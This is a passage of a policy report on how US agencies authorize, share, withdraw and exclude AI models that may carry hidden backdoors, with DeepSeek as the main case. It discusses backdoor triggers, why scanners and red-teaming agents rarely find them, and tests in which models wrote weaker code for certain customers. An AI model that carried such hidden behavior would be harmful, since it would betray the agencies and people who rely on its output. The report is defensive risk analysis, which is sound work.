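The office should suspend the summarizer before investigating an incident. A July 2026 memo from the Defense Department's CIO gives cybersecurity service providers at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command, according to *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026). At 50,000 files a year, the summarizer would process about 400 more files in 72 hours.

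A watch officer can act quickly but may not know who depends on the system. Carroll warns that security centers with administrative access to applications they do not understand can cause the outages they are meant to prevent. The office should tell its provider beforehand what will stop working if the summarizer goes offline.

### Withdrawing a model that other systems depend on

The office can turn off the summarizer in minutes, but removing its influence can take much longer. Suppose that after two years, a search tool contains 100,000 of its summaries, a case-management system uses them to rank new cases, and another team has trained a smaller model on them. The old summaries would still affect all three after the office switched the summarizer off.

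Staff would have to find each of these uses and mark, replace or delete the affected data. If they knew the trigger, they could use the logs to find which summaries to redo. Otherwise, comparing all 100,000 summaries with their files would take about 33,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

The guide notes that teams can run models in containers, which package software with everything it needs, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. This works well for a faulty update but poorly for a suspected backdoor, because the developer may have trained the same backdoor into the earlier version. In that case, the fallback should be a different tool, such as the office's old search software.

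The guide tells an office retiring a model to dispose of the weights, data, test results, containers and web applications. In the cloud, the office can do this by destroying the encryption keys. If it suspects a backdoor, it should give investigators an isolated copy to examine before disposal.

Rachel Bondi, a Navy technology official, told Federal News Network that her organization cares about how fast it can act on an adversary in a system, remove the adversary and return to normal. With a hidden backdoor, acting on the adversary could take years. But an office can practice returning to normal, for example by working without the summarizer for one day every six months. If it cannot get through that day, the authorizing official has little practical power to revoke the authorization.

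### Reciprocity

The Defense Department's guide recommends storing models in a catalog where other teams can find them and use them for different missions or fine-tune them for new tasks. A 2026 instruction makes reuse across the department the default for software more broadly, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

Reciprocity means that one organization uses another's assessment or authorization instead of doing its own. It can save a lot of duplicate work, such as checking the same data center twice. Carroll finds that it often fails in the military, and many programs start from scratch, because officials want different controls and documents, cannot easily find or open each other's packages, and have little incentive to try.

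Repeated approvals of an unverifiable model can be mistaken for repeated evidence that it is safe. Suppose a clean result from the weaker scanner in the earlier example lowers the first office's estimated probability of a backdoor from 5% to 3.7%. If nine more offices accept that result, the model has ten approvals, but the probability is still 3.7%. An official who mistook the approvals for ten independent scans would calculate about 0.25%. Even if all ten offices ran the scanner themselves, they would learn little more, because it would probably miss the same kinds of backdoor each time.

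An authorization also depends on its setting. The first official accepted the model because it had no outbound connection and investigators had to read whole files. A second office might connect it to the internet and let staff rely on the summaries. The guide requires a review of whether the existing evidence meets the needs of the new use. An office can safely reuse the hash check, the test results and the assessment of the host, provided it has the same file and configuration. Its own official still has to decide whether to accept a possible backdoor in the new setting.

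### Carroll's case for faster authorization

Carroll's CSET study proposes much broader reciprocity. She uses public documents and practitioners' accounts to follow an imaginary manager who wants to field a commercial drone swarm with AI. Her closest substitute for baseline data on approval times is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. More than half of the 20 had delays in getting credentials or access to document portals. Without better data, she could not measure how much time any reform would save.

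She also describes assessors who ask for physical hardware documents for cloud systems. In her drone example, the assessor has one or two weeks and does not know AI systems, and some of the usual documents are impossible to produce for a model. The same problems could realistically arise in the case-file office, and they support her claim that a slow review is not necessarily careful.

She argues for speed because waiting can do harm. She quotes Bryon Kroger, a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while critical software fixes waited for an ATO. Kroger now works at the software company Rise8, which has an interest in faster approvals, but his reasoning does not depend on that interest. In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, Kroger (2026) argues that if a system in use has 100 vulnerabilities and a new version has 90, blocking the new version makes users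 less safe. Officials have little reason to notice this harm, because they may be blamed for a breach but, as Carroll points out, have not had to answer for a delay. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 begins to change that by requiring timelines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal.

Carroll recommends a "presumption of adequacy", under which other military units could immediately use a system in a defined class once it met a published set of critical controls and had an ATO from any defense or intelligence official. AI agents would then continuously attack the system to find weaknesses (red teaming). A "no list" would exclude systems such as nuclear command and control. Carroll rejects a more radical proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, to skip assessment before launch and fine vendors afterwards, because a fine cannot undo the exposure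 of sensitive data.

This proposal is strong for ordinary software, because continuous attacks reveal more than an annual checklist and engineers can patch what the agents find. The agents would also help secure the system around an unverifiable model by looking for ways around the firewall or for text that hijacks the model.

The agents would do much less to find a backdoor. If they ran a million 1,000-token inputs every day for a year, they would cover at most about one in 2,700 of the possible three-token triggers. Kroger's comparison also fails here, because nobody can count the backdoors in two versions of a model to see which has fewer.

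The presumption would also let the first official decide for everyone. Carroll reports that programs already practice "authorizing official shopping", looking for an official who has time and seems to demand less. Under her proposal, a program that found one lenient official could spread an unverifiable model across the military before any other official had considered it.

Her plan could work if it made an exception for the model. Other units could presume that the host, its logging and its access controls were adequate, but an official would still have to accept each new use of the model. Her "no list" excludes certain missions and platforms, and could also exclude components that nobody can verify.

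### What happens when 200 systems share a model

Agencies that share a model face the same problem as an insurer whose policyholders all use the same model. Suppose 200 offices each run one system with a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The expected number of compromised systems is two whether the causes are independent or a single trigger would affect all 200 at once, but the probabilities that none or all of them are compromised differ widely between the two cases.

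| In one year | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised systems | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none is compromised | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that more than six are compromised | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are compromised | Practically zero | 1% |

Most real cases would fall between the two columns, because offices restrict their systems differently and a trigger might not reach every system. But the shared model would usually look safer, with no incidents in 99 years out of 100.

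The number of systems compromised at once matters because recovery depends on shared resources. If one specialist team can restore five systems a day, it can restore two within a day. Restoring 200 would take 40 working days, and many of the affected offices might be competing for the same replacement.

Each authorizing official sees only one system and may reasonably sign after reading that it has a 1% chance of compromise, limited potential damage and a working fallback. All 200 officials could sign without making a mistake, yet none of them would have accepted a 1% chance of losing every system at once. The impact rating does not reveal this risk either, because each office rates only the harm from its own system.

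One advantage of sharing a model is that the offices can pool their evidence. In the earlier review example, a single office had about a 7% chance of catching any of the five summaries that a trigger spoiled each year. If the same happened in all 200 offices, reviewers would catch about 14 a year. But if each office also found 20 ordinary omissions a year, those 14 would be mixed in with 4,000 others. Someone would notice the pattern only if all the offices reported their errors to one place and recorded whom each error favored. Pooling would not help if the trigger targeted a single office.

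Using several models makes it less likely that every system is compromised at once. If four unrelated models each run in 50 systems, the expected number of compromised systems is still two, and the chance that at least one group fails in a year rises to about 4%. The chance that all four fail in the same year is one in 100 million. However, assessors have to test four models.

No single office can make this choice, so someone has to own the risk for the whole group. The Defense Department's existing Information Security Risk Management Committee could keep a register of the systems that use each model and limit how many critical systems depend on any one model.

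### Derivatives and undisclosed base models

The register would need to record each model's ancestry as well as its name. Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model, called the base model, and release the result under a new name. The new model may keep a backdoor from the base model. If the four models in the example all came from the same base model, one trigger could still affect all 200 systems.

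An agency may not know that two products are related. In March 2026, the US company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning in its announcement that it was built on Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. A user noticed Kimi's name in a technical identifier, and Cursor then confirmed the connection. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Nothing in this case suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. But an agency that assessed Composer 2 from the announcement alone would have recorded only a US developer and counted Composer 2 and Kimi as unrelated models.

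If an agency has the weights of both models, it can compare them, because fine-tuning often leaves most weights close to their original values. If it can use a product only through an online service, it cannot make this comparison and depends on what the vendor discloses, and the vendor may have bought the model from someone else.

The Defense Department's 2026 software instruction could help identify the base model behind a product. ExecutiveGov reports that the instruction requires a risk assessment of third-party and open-source components, including possible foreign influence, and a software bill of materials that lists all third-party components and their dependencies. If the department counts a base model as a component, vendors will have to name it. An agency could also require vendors by contract to name the base model and ask for notice before they change it, partly because a government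 order against a developer may extend to products derived from its models.

Until a vendor answers, whoever keeps the register could assume that the product uses the base model most common among the agency's other systems. A missing answer would then never make the agency's systems look more diverse than they are.

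## Government orders that exclude a supplier

In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove those already in use. If the case-file office's model came from DeepSeek, a civilian authorizing official could no longer approve it alone. NIST would call this avoiding the risk, but DHS made the choice for every civilian office, regardless of how well each had restricted its model.

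### From Kaspersky to a standing procedure

In September 2017, DHS directed agencies to find any products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them within 90. DHS argued that antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, that some of the company's officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law could compel the company to help. It did not publicly claim to have found a backdoor. Kaspersky offered to open its source code to outside reviewers, but the ban remained in place.

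The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) grew out of that directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It replaced a one-off decision with a procedure:

1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body drawn from several agencies, investigates a supplier and recommends exclusion from purchases, removal from systems, or both. It does not publish the recommendation.
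2. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond unless it gets an extension.
3. Three officials can act on the recommendation: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt it, change it or decline it.
4. The official publishes any resulting order.
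5. The supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice of the order.

The first order came after almost seven years, in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence barred Acronis, a Swiss backup and security company, from intelligence purchases and systems. Three days later, the General Services Administration, which runs the government's shared purchasing, announced that it had removed Acronis products from its online catalog. The order for intelligence agencies therefore also made the products harder for other government buyers to buy.

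### What the DeepSeek order requires

DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) and most other accounts. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter June 26, and Cybernews' *US government purges DeepSeek over Beijing fears* (2026) gives July 26. DHS published the notice on October 20, and the signed order is in docket DHS-2026-0628, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes.

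The order covers civilian executive agencies, except for their national security systems and their systems for the most restricted intelligence. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, quotes the order's two parts, which differ slightly in scope. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchases, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The exclusion part does not mention third-party products. Read literally, the order would let an agency buy another company's tool built on DeepSeek and then require the agency to remove it immediately, which DHS is unlikely to have intended.

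Contractors whose civilian contracts contain the standard FASCSA clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or products created with DeepSeek, or used them while performing the contract. They must report any they find within three business days. Federal rules define a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has, without an internal or outside audit. A contractor could therefore search in good faith and still miss DeepSeek if its supplier never named the base model.

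Until an agency finishes the removal, DHS encourages it to monitor traffic, improve its logs, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity. These measures could reveal a model that sends files out, but they would do little about summaries that already omit facts or weak code that engineers have already installed elsewhere.

### How an agency can get an exception

An agency can ask DHS to exempt it from the order, waive part of it or allow more time. According to ExecutiveGov, the request must identify the order, the product and the exception sought, justify the exception, and describe other steps the agency will take to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or denies each request in writing. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that CISA has a team to oversee the order's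 implementation.

Requests are due within 60 days of the order's issuance. For an order signed on July 24, that would be September 22, four weeks before DHS published the order. DHS presumably told the agencies in July, so they may have been able to meet the deadline for tools they knew about. But if a contractor reported in November that one of its products contained a DeepSeek model, the agency would already have missed the deadline, unless DHS accepted a late request. CyberScoop instead describes a requirement to apply 60 days in advance, which would avoid this problem.

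An exception request is much like a small authorization package, with a use, a need and a set of safeguards. The case-file office could describe its offline server, its limit of one file at a time and its rule that investigators read whole files, but it would have difficulty showing need. CyberScoop reports that an agency must give a "compelling justification", such as being unable to carry out a mission-critical function. The office can return to its old search tool within a day, which is one of the best reasons to consider its use of the model acceptable but also suggests that it does not need the model.

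If CISA approved the request, the authorizing official would still have to decide whether to run the system. The approval would remove the order as an obstacle, but it would provide no new evidence about a backdoor unless CISA had intelligence about the developer.

### The defense and intelligence orders

The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own FASCSA orders against DeepSeek. Both are in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, and neither gives reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The law firm describes the civilian order as broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. Oddly, the widest restriction applies to the agencies with the least sensitive systems, possibly because Congress had already restricted DeepSeek elsewhere.

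Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026), a Turkish report, says a law passed in December 2025 limits the use of DeepSeek in intelligence and national security systems. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a provision that bans "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from the intelligence community's national security systems, with exceptions for national security and research. The provision may not cover a copy of the model that an agency runs itself, because a weights file is not obviously an application. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act also bars DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, from the Pentagon, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a partisan blog post.

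Many agencies had blocked DeepSeek's online service long before this. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that NASA prohibited its staff in January 2025 from using DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices and networks. The Agriculture Department blocked the service the same month and had recorded one attempt to reach it by June, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The Transportation Department at first had trouble finding all the web addresses to block. Blocking addresses keeps employees from reaching DeepSeek's servers but does not reveal whether a vendor's product contains a DeepSeek model.

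### The reasons DHS gave

Most of DHS's stated reasons concern data that users send to DeepSeek, such as a case file that an employee pastes into the company's app. Those reasons hardly apply to an office that runs the model's weights offline.

| DHS's concern | What it rests on | Weights on an offline server |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide access to company systems | The company's location and Chinese law | Does not apply, because nothing reaches those servers |
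| Creating an account reveals personal information, and the company may track users | Services that DeepSeek hosts | Does not apply, because there is no account |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | How the applications work | Does not apply while the host blocks outbound traffic |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app | May apply, but the app's flaws are not evidence about the weights |
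| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | A general warning | Applies, as it does to other developers' models |

DHS at least partly recognized the difference. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* quotes a passage in which DHS tied the account data and tracking to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models. But DHS made no separate rule for copies that run elsewhere.

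The claim closest to this report's subject is that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. DHS supported it with research on the iPhone app, which TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes to the security company NowSecure. The office never installs the app, and an app's security, such as how it handles passwords, doesn't show whether the model's weights contain a backdoor.

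The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* mentions what appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor in the company's code, with links to servers under Chinese government control. That finding came from the login code on DeepSeek's website. It is a serious reason to avoid the website, but an office that downloads only the weights never runs that code.

CrowdStrike's tests would have been more relevant because they found that DeepSeek-R1's own weights produced weaker code for certain customers, though they did not establish whether this was intentional. DHS may also have had classified evidence that it could not publish, and the council's access to such evidence is one of the main reasons to have a central procedure. Based on the published evidence, the order makes a good case against DeepSeek's hosted service but offers almost nothing specific about its weights.

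Albergotti (2025), in *DeepSeek’s hidden security risks foreshadow AI’s future*, drew this distinction soon after R1's release. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told him that the risks from the weights were more theoretical and would grow once companies gave models more power over computer systems, which many have since done. Stamos's point supports a rule that depends on what the model can do and is stricter for an agent with access to many systems than for an offline summarizer, whereas the DHS order treats both alike.

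Tamindir points out that the order does not separately mention copies of the weights that an agency runs itself. The weights are still a DeepSeek product in the ordinary sense. The technology news site The Register and Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the order as covering models hosted in the United States. Moussouris considers this excessive because hosting in the United States removes most of the data risk. She is right about the data, but any backdoor in the weights would remain wherever they ran.

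### What "developed using" could mean

Which products the removal clause covers depends on what "developed using DeepSeek implementations" means. CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Register, describes two readings. The clause might cover only products that need a DeepSeek model to work, such as a help desk that sends each question to one, or it might cover any product with code that a DeepSeek model wrote.

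The narrow reading is easier to enforce because a vendor normally knows which models its product calls. It also matches most of DHS's reasons, since a product that sends prompts to DeepSeek's servers exposes the same data as DeepSeek's app does.

Under the broad reading, an agency might have to remove a payroll program because one programmer used DeepSeek to write 50 lines of it in 2025. The vendor may have no record of that, and nobody could reliably tell from the lines which model wrote them. The broad reading has some justification, because a model that writes weak code for some customers could leave a flaw in a product that never contacts China. But people can read and test the finished code, which they cannot do with the model's weights, so a security review of the payroll program would probably address this risk better than trying to find out which tools its programmers used.

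Derived models fall between the two. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models that it trained further on R1's answers. These are plainly DeepSeek products, but a US company could do the same training and sell the result under its own name. That model would fit the words "developed using" and might have picked up some of R1's biases, but it would contain none of R1's weights.

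Gateways such as OpenRouter create another problem because they pass a user's request to one of many models, and CNews notes that the user may not know which one answered. An agency could reduce the problem by buying only from gateways that let it restrict requests to a list of permitted models and record which model answered. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the challenge will be to make such requirements "sufficiently clear and technically enforceable". The narrow reading would help considerably with that, provided DHS also stated how it treats derived models.

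### Developers missing from the order

DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the order. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA linked six companies to large-scale copying of US models' abilities: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Officials' concerns about Chinese developers therefore extend well beyond DeepSeek, although copying another company's model is not evidence of a backdoor.

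Alibaba is a visible omission. The Defense Department put it on a February 2026 list of Chinese military companies, then withdrew the list the same day, shortly before a possible trip by President Trump to Beijing, according to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026). The department published an almost identical list in June. DLA Piper (2026) identifies only one notable difference, which concerns two memory-chip makers, so Alibaba appears to be on the June list too. The list restricts defense contracts with the companies but does not order civilian agencies to remove anything, and downloading free weights does not involve a contract.

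An office could therefore comply with the DHS order by replacing DeepSeek's model with Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody could verify Qwen's hidden behavior either, and two companies found in tests that a Qwen model wrote weaker code for US government customers. DHS's argument about Chinese law would apply to Alibaba's servers as much as to DeepSeek's. The order may omit Alibaba only because the council has not finished, or has not started, its work on other developers, so an authorizing official should not treat a developer's absence from the order as clearance.

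### Exclusion does not require proof of a backdoor

A court case over a US developer shows how little the government has to prove to exclude a supplier. In March 2026, the Defense Department barred Anthropic's products, including its Claude models, from the department's supply chain under a part of FASCSA that lets an agency head exclude a supplier from the agency's own contracts. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision on September 25.

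Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court required only that the department's determination be reasonable. The department pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. It feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority held that a supplier can pose a supply chain risk under FASCSA without malicious intent, which the dissent would have required.

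The majority also accepted that how a developer trained a model can itself create the risk, even if the developer cannot reach or change the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A California district court had ruled against the department in August under a different procurement law, whose definition requires an "adversary". The appeals court distinguished that ruling instead of rejecting it, because FASCSA refers to what "any person" might do.

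The Anthropic case concerned a known disagreement about how the department could use a model, not a suspected backdoor, so the majority's reasoning may not apply to every FASCSA order. If it does, DHS would not need to find a trigger or show that DeepSeek meant harm to defend its order. The law could then be used against unverifiable models, for which such proof may never exist. An exclusion order would also be weak evidence that a model has a backdoor. An agency that raised its estimate of the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 90% because of the DeepSeek order would be assuming that DHS had made a finding it did not make.

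### The case for exclusion by source

The best argument for exclusion is that it lets the government act on good reasons to distrust a developer without having to detect hidden behavior in the developer's models.

A central order can also draw on better information about the developer. An authorizing official in the case-file office knows how investigators use the summaries but probably knows nothing about the developer's relations with Chinese intelligence. The council can ask the agencies that know about those relations, so it can better estimate the probability of a backdoor, though the office can better estimate the damage.

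When 200 offices share a model, they could all fail together, and no single office is responsible for that risk. An order excluding the supplier also makes one person responsible for it, and prevents a program from searching for a lenient official who will sign the authorization.

Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends heavily on the replacement. In the earlier example, the restricted summarizer could cause $5 million of damage, and the office put the probability of a backdoor at 3.7% after a clean scan, so the expected damage was $185,000 a year. If the office could switch to a model from a developer it trusts more, with a 1% probability of a backdoor, the expected damage would fall to $50,000 a year. Switching would be worthwhile if it reduced the office's current savings of $1.5 million a year by less than $135,000, or 9%. If the only alternative had the same 3.7% probability of a backdoor,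 the office would gain nothing by switching. If there were no alternative, the office would give up $1.5 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $185,000.

### The case against it

The main objection to such an order is that it imposes one answer on offices whose situations differ. In the earlier Air Force example, the same model was acceptable for summarizing public comments but not for changing aircraft-inspection software. Forbidding both uses is simple to enforce but sometimes wrong. The exception process could correct this, but a test based on mission-critical need favors offices that depend on the model over those that could use it safely.

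A developer's nationality is also an imperfect guide to whether a model has a backdoor. An employee at a trusted company could plant one, and outsiders can poison the public text that every developer collects. Excluding a supplier doesn't remove these risks. It may even increase them if officials become less careful afterward, or if all 200 offices switch to the same replacement.

The government also needs researchers to study the excluded models. FedScoop reports that the need for research exceptions has complicated efforts in Congress to ban DeepSeek. CAISI could not have tested DeepSeek's models without running them, and a rule that barred government researchers from doing so would leave the council with less evidence for its next decision. An exception is easy to justify for isolated research systems, since nobody relies on the model's output.

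China's government objects on different grounds. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "the over-generalization of national security", TechRadar reports. China has an interest in the outcome, so its objection is weak evidence about DeepSeek. But given the published reasons for the orders, the criticism could be fair as it applies to the model's weights.

Excluding DeepSeek's hosted service seems justified, because the data risk is well documented and many alternatives exist. The published case for excluding the model's weights when they run on isolated servers is much weaker. A better order would have banned the weights by default in systems with network access or control over important records, and let authorizing officials approve other uses under published conditions. This would be less simple for DHS to administer, because it would have to check those conditions.

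### Britain's inspection of Huawei

For almost a decade, Britain closely inspected a distrusted supplier's products instead of excluding the supplier. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, paid for the centre and gave it source code, and staff with British security clearances did the inspections. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British security official oversaw the centre and reported each year.

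In 2018, the board wrote that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019, it reported further serious defects. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. Engineers who patched one copy could easily miss the others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that they came from interference by the Chinese state.

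The inspectors also struggled to show that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into a program that a machine can run was so inconsistent that the centre could not reliably reproduce the result. A careful review of the source code might therefore have missed something in the installed version.

An agency that downloads a model can use the hash to confirm that the file it runs is the one it evaluated. The British inspectors had no such check for Huawei's equipment, but they could read its source code line by line, which the agency cannot do with a model file. Even with source code, funding from Huawei and years of practice, the inspectors could not give full assurance, which is a reason to doubt that a large enough evaluation center could clear AI models.

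In January 2020, British ministers responded to the limited assurance by containing Huawei rather than removing it immediately. They classed it as a high-risk vendor, kept it out of the sensitive core of 5G networks and limited it to 35% of the rest. The cap also reduced the damage that would follow if all of Huawei's equipment failed at once.

The UK government changed course in July 2020. New US sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so the company would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. Pressure from the United States and from members of the governing party also contributed to the reversal. The government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after December 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected its 2020 decisions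 to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Removal did not become a legal requirement until October 2022, and the requirement applied to 35 operators.

The deadline is long because equipment on thousands of masts is hard to replace. DHS could ask for immediate removal because an office can delete a weights file in minutes, though deleting everything built on the model's output would take longer. Under the British approach, unlike the DeepSeek order, assessors published what they could not establish, and ministers could adjust the restrictions as those gaps changed.

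### Australia's direction and the bills in Congress

Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems and devices on February 4, 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The Department of Home Affairs directed agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and prevent their use. The direction binds departments and most agencies, but not government-owned corporations such as Australia Post and the broadcaster ABC. An earlier Australian direction, on the video app TikTok, let an agency keep the app if it had a legitimate business reason and took precautions such as using a separate device. That exception is a useful model for research on DeepSeek because it depends on where the app is used as well as why it is needed.

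Australia's concerns were also mainly about data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Australia, Italy, Taiwan and South Korea acted because of how the app manages users' data. In the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), Professor Reimer, an Australian academic, argued that the country of origin was irrelevant because government data should not leave secure Australian systems at all. A rule based on that principle would ban employees from pasting files into any foreign chatbot but permit the case-file office's offline server.

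The United States has begun to write rules of this kind alongside its bans. ExecutiveGov reports that, from October 19, 2026, new contract provisions from the General Services Administration forbid contractors to train language models on government data, use that data for advertising or sell it. These provisions protect data regardless of who made the model, but they do not address what the model might do with data it is allowed to read.

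Congress has considered several broader bills. A House bill of February 2025 would have banned DeepSeek from government devices, and a Senate bill a few weeks later would have banned it from government networks too. CNews reports that the House bill did not advance. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much wider ban that would have covered imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China. The *No Adversarial AI Act*, introduced in June 2025, would create a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a process for removing systems from it, according to FedScoop. In January 2026, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* proposed changes to the council, including new legal categories such as a "source of concern" and a "designated order".

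A registry would close the gap that lets an office replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model, but it would need a standard of proof for removals. DHS will face the same question by July 2027, when it has to complete its first yearly review of the DeepSeek order. DeepSeek could address the concerns about its servers and app by moving the servers and fixing the app's flaws, but a clean scan would not resolve a concern about hidden behavior. DHS would have to decide whether full training records, independent retraining or restricted use would be enough. If nothing would be, it should state that the exclusion is permanent.
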